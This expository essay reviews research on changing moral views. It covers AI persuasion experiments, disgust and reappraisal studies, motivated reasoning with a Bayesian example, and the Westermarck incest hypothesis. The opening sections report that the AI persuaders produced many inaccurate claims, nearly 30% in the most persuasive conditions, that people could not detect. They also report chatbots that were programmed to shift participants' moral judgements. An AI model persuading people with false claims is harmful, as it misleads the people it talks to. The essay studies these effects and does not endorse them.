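The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed explained the difference, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

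This is strong evidence that the amount of text mattered, and reasonable evidence that the number of claims did. It isn't a clean test of facts, because when the researchers restricted the AI, people also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned from it fell nearly twice as much, which favours the information explanation without excluding the others.

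It is also unclear how the claims worked. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The first two possibilities are ordinary factual arguments, like the one that changed the demolition chief's mind. The third is different because the listener may not connect any of the claims to a principle, or even remember them. The main outcome in both projects was agreement with a policy, so we can't tell from the results which factual beliefs changed. In terms of the formula for Ana and Boris, the researchers measured condemnation but not the probability of harm.

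### Accuracy and the effect of false claims

A good deal of the information was inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. With one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

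The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model that the researchers told to make things up made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones and adds bad ones.

In the 2026 experiments, the models' accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes in opinion. People could barely tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

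Inaccurate information can change a view through the listener's own principles. If a man opposes a policy only because he thinks it will kill people, a false statistic he believes can change his mind as easily as a true one. The change would show that his judgement was non-basic, but not that he understood the issue better. Marshall assumed that an informed public would be correctly informed, but these conversations gave people information that was not always correct.

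### How long the changes lasted

A month after one of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the comparison with human persuaders rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

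The two projects used different models and issues, so their figures don't form a single curve, but they suggest that much of the change fades within weeks and nearly all of it within a year. Something similar happened to Bohm's students, although they had spent a month on the subject rather than a quarter of an hour. A small effect did remain, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only been trying to please the researchers, or answering carelessly, would show hardly any effect months later.

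A separate experiment in the same project looked at behaviour. People talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give away any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

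Most people presumably think it is good to help children, so the AI had to persuade them that a small sum would make a difference, not overcome a moral objection. But people also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on everything else the researchers asked about, including how much it stirred their emotions, so facts may not have been the only reason people donated.

### When the subject is right and wrong

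Two smaller experiments asked people about right and wrong directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. The participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the midpoint, and for a stricter view if they had rated it below.

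All 47 people who returned two weeks later had discussed at least one act with a chatbot that argued for leniency. Their average rating for these acts was 7.5 at first, 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had also heard arguments for a stricter view, the average rating for the acts those arguments addressed rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

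These changes lasted at least two weeks. But an act rated 6.8 is still well on the immoral side of the scale, so people who heard the case for leniency generally still condemned the act, only a little less. The acts people came to judge more harshly were ones they had not minded much to begin with. Neither result shows anyone giving up a deep moral response. Punishment ratings also moved less consistently than immorality ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought the wrongdoer deserved.

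The design also has a weakness. People who give an unusually high or low rating one day tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. It would have been more convincing to compare people whose ratings started equally high, giving half of them arguments for leniency and the other half none.

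The other experiment, reported by Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, changed the principles people applied and kept the facts the same. In it, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas, then a week later discussed each dilemma with a chatbot and judged it again. The chatbot argued from deontological rules with some people and from utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest overall well-being, with others. The researchers statistically estimated how strongly each person leaned towards rules and, separately, towards outcomes.

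People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned more towards rules afterwards, and those who had talked to the utilitarian one leaned more towards outcomes. Neither group significantly changed how much weight it gave the other consideration. After two weeks, the two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation on rules and about three quarters of one on outcomes. The effect on rules had weakened, but both groups remained well above where they had started.

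The facts stipulated in the dilemma were the same each time, so new information about what would happen probably did not change these answers. The chatbots may have drawn attention to a principle that people already half accepted, which would fit Haidt's claim that arguments persuade by triggering new intuitions. Or people may have followed the reasoning and accepted its conclusion, as Greene's model allows.

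However, the participants judged the same 20 dilemmas on all three occasions, so some may have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot two weeks earlier without having adopted its principle. Lyu and colleagues partly addressed this worry in a second experiment, in which the chatbots also influenced how people evaluated social and political policies. Hypothetical dilemmas are also easier to reconsider than a view someone has defended for years among friends who share it.

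## How emotional arousal affects moral persuasion

People who feel strongly about a moral view are often hard to persuade. Whether the feeling itself makes them harder to persuade depends on what emotion contributes to the judgement. For example, a man who hears that his neighbour cooked and ate her dog after it died might feel sick and say that she did something wrong. His disgust may have caused this judgement, so that without it he would have seen nothing wrong. It may only have made him condemn her more severely, or it may have kept him from taking in her defence. Or it may have accompanied the judgement without affecting it.

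To tell these apart, an experimenter could calm some people down, leave others upset, and give half of each group a good argument.

| What the emotion does | Effect of calming people without an argument | Effect of the argument on calm people |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the judgement | They no longer condemn the act | Little condemnation left to change |
| Intensifies it | They condemn the act less severely | Same as on upset people |
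| Narrows attention | None | Larger than on upset people |
| Merely accompanies it | None | Same as on upset people |

The invented figures for Ana show why the experiment needs to include the argument as well as the calming. She put the probability of harm at 0.6, and good evidence lowered it to 0.1, which cut her condemnation from 58 to 18. Suppose that when she is upset she takes in only part of the evidence and lowers her estimate to 0.4. Her condemnation then falls by only 16 points, to 42, so calming her first would make the evidence more than twice as effective. Now suppose instead that calming her only removes the 10 points that don't depend on harm. Her condemnation then starts at 48 and falls to 8, the same 40-point drop as if she had stayed upset. In both cases Ana ends up condemning the act less if she is calm, but calming her makes her more open to argument only in the first.

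### Experiments that induce disgust

Most experiments on whether emotion causes or intensifies moral judgements have used disgust. Anger usually comes from thinking that somebody has done wrong, so an experimenter who makes people angry may already have changed their moral views. But a bad smell can disgust people without making them think that anybody has done wrong. Psychologists call this disgust *incidental* because it has nothing to do with the act that people are judging.

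In the earliest published experiment, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". They judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained that word. Schnall and her colleagues (2008) then disgusted people with fart spray, a filthy desk, a revolting memory, or the toilet scene from *Trainspotting*. They also found harsher judgements, though in three of the four experiments only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

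Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, on whether inducing disgust makes moral judgements harsher. On average, disgusted participants judged more harshly by 0.11 standard deviations, so the induced disgust explained about 0.3% of the variation in moral judgements. The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments were more likely to be published if they found an effect. When Landy and Goodwin statistically corrected the published results for this bias, the effect disappeared.

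Some attempts to repeat Schnall's results also failed. In another of her experiments, people who washed their hands after watching the film clip judged less harshly than people who didn't. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated it with enough participants to have a 99% chance of detecting such an effect, and found no difference. Another team tried to reproduce the spray result and couldn't. In almost all the failed experiments that Landy and Goodwin describe, the researchers had checked that participants felt disgusted. These participants judged much as they would have without the disgust, as one would expect if disgust merely accompanies moral judgement.

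The average effect was larger when the disgust came from a taste or smell. The largest effect among those experiments came from one where people drank a bitter liquid. But when Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated that experiment in several laboratories, the drink did not reliably make people's judgements harsher.

Even 0.11 is probably too high an estimate of disgust's effect. Landy and Goodwin point out that someone at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that someone watching a drug addict search a toilet may disapprove of him. That annoyance or disapproval may have made the later judgements harsher, with disgust contributing little.

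### May's case against disgust, and the replies

The philosopher Joshua May had already questioned these experiments in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (2014) by looking at what the ratings meant. In one of Wheatley and Haidt's stories, a student representative called Dan picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. On a scale from 0 ("not at all morally wrong") to 100 ("extremely morally wrong"), hypnotised participants gave Dan an average of 14, compared with 2.7 from the others. May points out that 14 is still well on the side of having done nothing wrong, although several philosophers had written that the hypnotised participants condemned Dan.

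May also notes that the effect was significant for only two of the six stories in Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment and one of the seven in their second. With the fart spray, average ratings moved from 3.75 to about 3.2 on a seven-point scale where lower numbers were harsher. For comparison, he cites an experiment on legibility. People who read a clearly printed story after three that were hard to read rated the wrongdoing in it 7.54 out of 10, while people who read the same story in difficult print after three clear ones rated it 8.70. He suggests that disgust may affect moral judgement about as much as legibility does. He accepts that disgust might make a judgement slightly more severe, but claims that no experiment had shown it turning "acceptable" into "wrong".

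Inbar and Pizarro argue in *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment* that disgust intensifies condemnation mainly where there is a threat of disease, as with food, sex and strangers. That could explain why the average effect is so small when experiments cover many kinds of wrongdoing. But Landy and Goodwin found that induced disgust had no more effect on judgements of sexual and food taboos than on judgements of other wrongs.

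A better reply is that these experiments manipulate disgust at something other than the act being judged. Everyone who reads about Julie and Mark feels whatever disgust the story arouses, whether or not the room smells bad. The smell may add little to that, and people may realise that it has nothing to do with the siblings. Landy and Goodwin accept that emotions nobody measured could still be the main cause of moral judgments. But this reply only shows that a large effect remains possible. To find one, researchers would have to change what people feel about the act itself.

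Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how severe their moral judgements are. Landy and Piazza, in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgements, and that easily disgusted people give more extreme ratings of things that have nothing to do with morality. Some people may simply react strongly to everything, so these correlations can't settle whether disgust itself makes moral judgements more severe.

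When disgust and concern about harm favor opposite choices, harm seems to matter more. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) asked people about dilemmas in which somebody could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their disgust or sympathy did.

### Anger, disgust and new circumstances

Russell and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Moral Anger Is More Flexible Than Moral Disgust*, ran something close to Sen's test for basic judgements, except that the participants supplied the circumstances themselves. Each of 97 students read that a man called Joe had done one of four things: kicked a dog, eaten a dead dog, abused his power in a sexual relationship at work, or had a sexual relationship at work despite a large age gap. The students rated how wrong this was and how angry and disgusted they felt.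 Then they listed up to five things that could change their opinion, imagined that all of them were true, and rated everything again.

About 80% of the students said something could change their opinion. On a nine-point scale, the average wrongness rating fell from 7.46 to 5.32 for the kick and the abuse of power, and from 5.46 to 4.69 for eating the dog and the age-gap relationship. Students tended to become less angry about the kick and the abuse of power and, if anything, slightly angrier about the other two acts. Their disgust did not change significantly for any of the four acts. Changes in anger, but not in disgust, predicted changes in judgement.

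Other experiments by the same researchers fit this pattern. In *Moral anger, but not moral disgust, responds to intentionality* (2011), people's anger depended on whether someone had caused harm and meant to, while their disgust depended on whether someone had broken a norm about the body, such as the one against eating human flesh. In *Social Justifications for Moral Emotions* (2011), people who explained their feelings about paedophiles gave more elaborate reasons for anger than for disgust.

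The students came to see eating the dog and the age-gap relationship as less wrong while feeling as disgusted as before, which suggests that disgust does not necessarily hold a judgement in place. This resembles the dual attitude Haidt describes. Students had also judged these two acts less wrong to begin with, so the ratings had less room to fall.

The results for anger can also be interpreted in more than one way. A student who imagines that the dog was attacking a child may stop being angry because she no longer thinks Joe did wrong, in which case the change in judgement caused the change in anger.

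### Calming people before they judge

*Reappraisal* means thinking about a situation in a way that makes it less upsetting, for example by viewing it as a doctor would. Unlike a bad smell, it can change what people feel about the act they are judging. In *Liberating Reason From the Passions*, Feinberg, Willer and colleagues (2012) studied reappraisal using disgusting moral dilemmas. People who tended to reappraise deliberated longer and made fewer intuitive judgements. In an experiment, the researchers told some participants to reappraise their reactions while watching an upsetting film. They then reported weaker emotions about the dilemmas than people who had just watched the film, and the weaker emotions led to fewer intuitive judgements.

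Feinberg, Antonenko and colleagues (2013), in *Gut Check*, found a similar effect on a political question. Conservatives who were told to reappraise their reactions expressed more support for same-sex marriage than those in the control group.

These researchers mostly relied on what people said they felt, which is a poor measure of bodily disgust because "disgusted" in everyday English often means something close to "angry". *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether wrongdoing makes people physically disgusted or "moral disgust" is only a figure of speech.

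Lee, Sohn and Fowler (2013), in *Emotion Regulation as the Foundation of Political Attitudes*, also measured heart rate. They showed people pictures of things like cockroaches and dirty toilets, and told some of them to reappraise the pictures by staying detached or looking for something positive. Disgust slows the heart, and the average heart rate of people who only watched fell from 73.6 beats a minute to 70.6. The average for people who reappraised barely changed, from 74.8 to 74.3. People told to hide their feelings slowed down about as much as those who only watched. "Arousal" is therefore a misleading word for disgust, which may slow the pulse rather than speed it up as anger does.

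In an earlier online experiment with the same pictures, people who reappraised reported less disgust and gave less weight to purity when deciding what is right and wrong. The weight they gave to harm, fairness, loyalty and authority did not change detectably. But Lee and colleagues did not ask people how disgusted they felt in the heart-rate experiment, so it is unclear how closely disgust matched the bodily response. They also excluded seven people who failed to reappraise but nobody from the control group, so the remaining reappraisers may have been people who find it easy to calm down.

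Reappraisal can change behaviour too. *Emotion Regulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an experiment by Grecucci and colleagues, who taught people to reappraise and found that they then rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game, though the offers were just as unfair. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so people who do it give up their own share to punish unfairness.

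These experiments are better evidence that emotion intensifies moral judgement than the experiments with smells and dirty desks. They don't isolate emotion completely, because telling people to think about something objectively also invites them to reason about it. The experimenters also didn't try to persuade the calm participants with facts or arguments. Feinberg and Willer's finding about longer deliberation suggests that calm people might listen more carefully, but people can also spend longer thinking up reasons for a view they already hold.

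### Moral conviction

Emotion may matter more at an earlier stage, when people come to see an issue as moral. Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. Wisneski and Skitka (2017), in *Moralization Through Moral Shock*, showed people various pictures and then asked them about abortion. Pictures of aborted foetuses strengthened people's moral conviction about abortion, and disgust explained this better than anger or beliefs about harm did. Disgusting pictures of other things did not have this effect.

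This supports the reply May's critics need, because disgust made a difference when it was about the issue itself. However, a picture of an aborted foetus also gives people information, or at least reminds them what an abortion involves. Some viewers may have become more convinced because of what they saw, with disgust as a by-product.

Moral conviction seems to make people more resistant to social pressure. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka found that people with a stronger moral conviction against torture conformed less to a majority that supported it. But people who resist a majority may still listen to evidence.

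Arousal therefore probably explains only a small part of people's resistance to facts. Induced disgust has little or no effect on moral judgments, and even calm participants in Royzman's study could have doubted that Julie and Mark escaped harm. Calming people seems to make their judgments somewhat less severe. But researchers have rarely calmed people and then argued with them, so there is no good evidence yet that calming people also makes them more responsive to argument.

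## How motivated reasoning protects a moral view

A person can be calm and still resist a fact by finding fault with the evidence for it. A supporter of the death penalty might read a study that found executions don't deter murder and object that it covered only 14 states. That criticism is fair. But if she would have accepted the same study without checking how many states it covered had it found that executions do deter murder, she is judging it by its conclusion as well as its methods.

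Psychologists often explain such cases as motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines the motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. Some people want to be accurate, which generally makes them think harder. Others want to reach a particular conclusion, and "motivated reasoning" usually refers to their reasoning.

Kunda argues that people can't believe something just by wanting to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish influences what they remember, how strictly they judge evidence, and what further beliefs they form. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered and argued different things if they had wanted a different conclusion.

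Kunda and her colleagues tested how motivation affects memory by leading some people to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. But in both groups, extraverts still described themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, because their memories limited what they could believe about themselves.

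Similar evidence suggests that people apply a stricter standard to unwelcome claims. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. In a caffeine experiment that Kunda describes, people with a reason to dislike a medical study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods. They could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones, but they rated them all lower.

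A heavy coffee drinker has an obvious reason to want coffee to be safe, but the reasons for protecting a moral view are less obvious. A person may not want to have been wrong for years or to disagree with her friends. She may also find it uncomfortable to think that an act is wrong and yet does a great deal of good.

### Two studies of deterrence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on stricter standards, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. From 151 students, they picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred crime and one finding the opposite. For each study, the student first saw only the result, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so differences in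 method couldn't explain how students rated the studies.

Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Lord and his colleagues called this *biased assimilation*, meaning that people accept welcome evidence at face value but examine unwelcome evidence critically. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and found the same pattern (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2018).

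| How convincing the study was (from −8 to 8) | Study finding deterrence | Study finding the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

The 1979 experiment is also famous for finding *polarisation*. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. If mixed evidence usually has this effect, giving people facts about a moral controversy can make their disagreement worse.

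The evidence for polarisation is much weaker, though. After seeing only the result cards, both groups reported moving towards each result. Supporters moved 0.7 points against the death penalty after the unwelcome result, and discounted it only after reading criticisms supplied by the researchers. Kunda concluded that people will believe undesirable evidence if they can't refute it. The students were also estimating how much their own views had changed, which people may not be good at, and the study had no comparison group that read something else.

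Guess and Coppock fixed both problems. They randomly assigned 287 supporters and 395 opponents of the death penalty to read different pairs of studies, then compared the groups' final views. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two studies in favour of deterrence believed in it more than people who read two against it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their views of the death penalty itself differed less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. The evidence therefore changed the factual belief more than the moral view, as one would expect if deterrence was never the main reason for that view.

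They found no backlash in experiments on the minimum wage and gun control either, although they ran the gun control survey within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Averages could hide a few people who moved against the evidence. Kuhn and Lao had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. Biased assimilation therefore seems to weaken the effect of unwelcome facts without usually reversing it.

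### Factual beliefs that follow the verdict

People can also protect a moral view by changing what they believe about the act. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five faces an uncomfortable conflict between that view and the lives the killing would save. The conflict disappears if she decides that the killing probably wouldn't save them.

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found signs of motivated reasoning in how people judged both invented dilemmas and real ones such as capital punishment. The more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good they expected it to do. This correlation alone doesn't show which belief influences the other, since someone who thinks executions achieve nothing may come to see them as wrong in themselves. In a further experiment, Liu and Ditto gave people essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or wrong.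 The essays contained no information about its effects, but readers' beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks still shifted to match the arguments.

Some students who condemned Julie and Mark could not believe that the night would have no bad consequences. Royzman and his colleagues conceded that these students might have expected harm because they had already condemned the pair, and Liu and Ditto's results make this more plausible for some of them. If so, a student whom an interviewer talked out of one harm might think of another.

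A belief adopted to defend a moral view can also become someone else's reason for holding that view. *What is right is right*, by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, describes a process in which people come to see an issue as moral, then find factual-sounding justifications for their view, which the people around them then reinforce. A teenager who grows up hearing that executions save lives may support them for that reason, even if her parents adopted the claim to defend a view they already held. Evidence about whether executions deter crime might then change her mind but not her parents'.

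### Reasons offered after a decision

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their first choice whatever they read, and they rated the reasons for it more highly than the reasons against it.

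Some of the participants may have weighed the same arguments before choosing, so the result doesn't necessarily show that they were dismissing good ones. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, tried to address this in a similar experiment with 3,001 people. They used less prominent political issues, such as fracking and the gold standard, and asked participants after each reason whether they had considered it before. Participants still favoured reasons on their own side after the researchers accounted for these answers and for how much participants already knew. Many of those who kept their position after reading both sides became more confident in it.

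People might also keep their first answer without wanting to defend it. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several known tendencies that would have this effect, such as preferring whatever one has already chosen and adjusting too little from a starting estimate. How people rate the reasons is better evidence of bias than how many people switched, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from wanting to defend the first answer.

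A person who defends a moral answer may not hold a firm view. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* reports an experiment in which a trick survey reversed some of people's moral answers after they had given them. Many participants didn't notice and defended the opposite of what they had originally said. This supports Haidt's claim that people construct reasons after making a judgment. But it is also a problem for him, because someone with a strong gut feeling about the issue ought to have felt that the reversed answer was wrong.

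People's moral judgments can also change for no apparent reason. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that when people judged the same dilemmas on several occasions, those who changed their answer once were more likely to change it again. Only a small proportion of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it with someone. So some people who switched in Stanley's experiments may not have been responding to the reasons.

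Thinking for longer doesn't clearly help either. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 199 students, most of them taking a moral philosophy course, over a semester. Students who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident in their moral judgements but were no more likely to have changed them.

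### Are better reasoners more biased?

If people protect their views by finding flaws in evidence, those who are good at finding flaws might protect them best. The law professor Dan Kahan has made a similar argument. He explained in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as quick reactions.

Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed some participants the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of those who didn't use it improved, compared with 75% of those who did. But the cream looks effective at a glance because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the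 same numbers presented as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and his colleagues called this *motivated numeracy*.

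Later attempts to find motivated numeracy have had mixed results. Connor and colleagues (2020) ran a modified version of the original experiment with Western Europeans and questions about immigration. People again interpreted numbers better when the answer suited them, but the most numerate were not more polarised. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, committing to their analysis in advance, and did not find the effect. So skill with numbers doesn't seem to prevent bias, but the evidence that it makes bias worse is shaky.

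### When distrust is reasonable

Some of these findings may not be due to motivated reasoning, because a surprising result is some evidence that whoever produced it made a mistake. If a friend reports that a stage magician really can read minds, most people will rightly conclude that the friend missed the trick.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how large this effect can be. In a hypothetical example, Clara is 90% sure that a practice is harmful, and then a study finds no harm. A reliable study would report this with probability 0.2 if the practice is harmful and 0.8 if it isn't, while an unreliable study would report it with probability 0.5 either way.

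If Clara fully trusts the study, her belief that the practice is harmful becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

Now suppose she gives the study only a 20% chance of being reliable. The probability of a no-harm result is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44 if the practice is harmful, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56 if it isn't. Her belief becomes

(0.9 × 0.44) / (0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.56) = 0.88.

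Clara's belief that the practice is harmful has hardly changed. Her trust in the study has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.12, because she thinks a reliable study would probably have found harm. If the same study had found harm, her trust would have risen to about 0.27. An observer would see her trusting the study less because of its conclusion, as the students did in 1979, although she has no wish for the practice to be harmful and may hope that it isn't.

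Kunda accepted that this could explain the 1979 ratings, since each side may have found one of the studies less plausible. Koehler (1993) found that scientists also judged research to be higher quality when it agreed with what they already believed. He argued that a Bayesian could defend this, though he had reservations about whether scientists actually work that way.

The calculation is only as reliable as the numbers that go into it. If Clara became 90% sure of the harm because she already found the practice disgusting, her response to the study is reasonable given her starting point, but the starting point may not be. She could also mistakenly count the surprise twice, by setting her trust in the study at 20% only after seeing the result and then lowering it again.

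### What reasonable distrust leaves out

In this simple model, Clara can't become more certain by reading two equally good studies with opposite results. The second cancels the first, and she is back at 90%. So the model doesn't explain why people who read both sides in Stanley's experiment often became more confident. Guess and Coppock point out that more complicated Bayesian models can even produce backlash if people interpret the same evidence differently. But a model that fits almost any reaction is hard to test by watching how people react.

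A better test is to compare people who have the same prior beliefs but different wishes. Kunda did this in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Men who consumed a lot didn't show the same doubt, so the result is hard to explain as distrust of a claim that contradicted what heavy consumers already believed. However, the wish in this study was about health, not morality.

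Liu and Ditto's essays are harder for the Bayesian account to explain. Learning that someone considers executions inherently wrong shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how many murders executions prevent. A confident moral argument would be poor evidence about their effects, though a reader might have taken it as evidence.

Some people admit that they believe more than their evidence supports. Psychologists Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo studied dilemmas such as whether to believe that a friend is guilty of a crime when the evidence points that way. In the three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that impartial reasoning didn't support. In the pair's later paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), people recognised that moral concerns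 had influenced their own beliefs and still thought they had reasoned as they should.

Clara wouldn't accept this description of herself, because she thinks she is following the evidence. The description also doesn't fit Kunda's account, on which people need to feel objective. Whether people think they are impartial also affects what might persuade them. Someone who thinks she has been impartial may reconsider if she learns that she would have accepted the same study with the opposite result. Someone who believes in her friend's innocence out of loyalty already knows she isn't impartial, and would have to be persuaded that loyalty is a bad reason for her belief.

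## Where moral intuitions come from

A claim about where an intuition came from can be false, and a person who revises a moral view because of a false claim about its origin only replaces one error with another. Researchers have closely studied the origins of two intuitions in particular: the condemnation of sibling incest and the objection to killing one person with one's own hands to save several.

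### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a woman hears about Julie and Mark and immediately thinks they did wrong. Natural selection might explain her reaction. The children of close relatives tend to be less healthy, so people who avoided sex with their siblings left more descendants. An immediate psychological process might also explain it. Perhaps she pictured herself with her own brother, felt disgusted, and condemned the couple as a result. Or she may have learned the judgement from a family and a church that treated incest as unthinkable.

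All three explanations could be true of her at once. Selection could have produced the mechanism, while her upbringing taught her which relatives count. Biologists distinguish *ultimate* explanations of why a trait evolved from *proximate* explanations of how it works in an individual. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other. If researchers found that disgust made her condemn the couple, they would still not know whether she had inherited or learned that disgust.

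### Westermarck's hypothesis

In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. He thought this instinct had evolved to prevent inbreeding, since children who grow up together are usually siblings. Because the instinct can't detect kinship directly, unrelated children who grow up together should develop the aversion too.

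Westermarck also thought that this private aversion gave rise to the public taboo. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, call these two claims the aversion hypothesis and the expression hypothesis, and point out that proving the first would not prove the second.

The best-known evidence for the aversion comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted a young girl and raised her alongside the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these "minor" marriages with "major" ones, in which the couple first met on their wedding day. Among more than 14,000 marriages, major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce. Minor marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often when the girl was adopted younger, especially before age three.

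Minor marriages also had lower status, and families may have treated adopted girls badly. These disadvantages could explain the overall difference, but they less easily explain why the age of adoption mattered, though a girl who left her parents as a baby may have had a harder childhood than one who left at eight. Shor and Simchai also object that fertility and divorce are indirect measures of attraction, and that feeling less attracted to someone is not the same as feeling averse to them.

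Israeli kibbutzim seemed to offer a cleaner test. Until the early 1980s, most of these communities raised children in same-age groups that ate, slept and bathed together. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from kibbutzim and found only 14 from the same peer group (Shor, 2015, *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*). But a later reanalysis found that this was close to the number expected by chance, given how many other partners were available.

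Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in this system about their feelings toward their peers. More than half remembered a strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer, and almost nobody reported aversion. Many said that their kibbutz had disapproved of romance within the group, so culture could partly explain why so few peers married each other. But the interviews had no comparison group, and Shor accepts that people may still have found their peers less attractive than outsiders.

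Childhood closeness probably reduces sexual attraction somewhat, and the main evidence is the age pattern in Taiwan. The kibbutz evidence gives little reason to think that closeness alone produces aversion.

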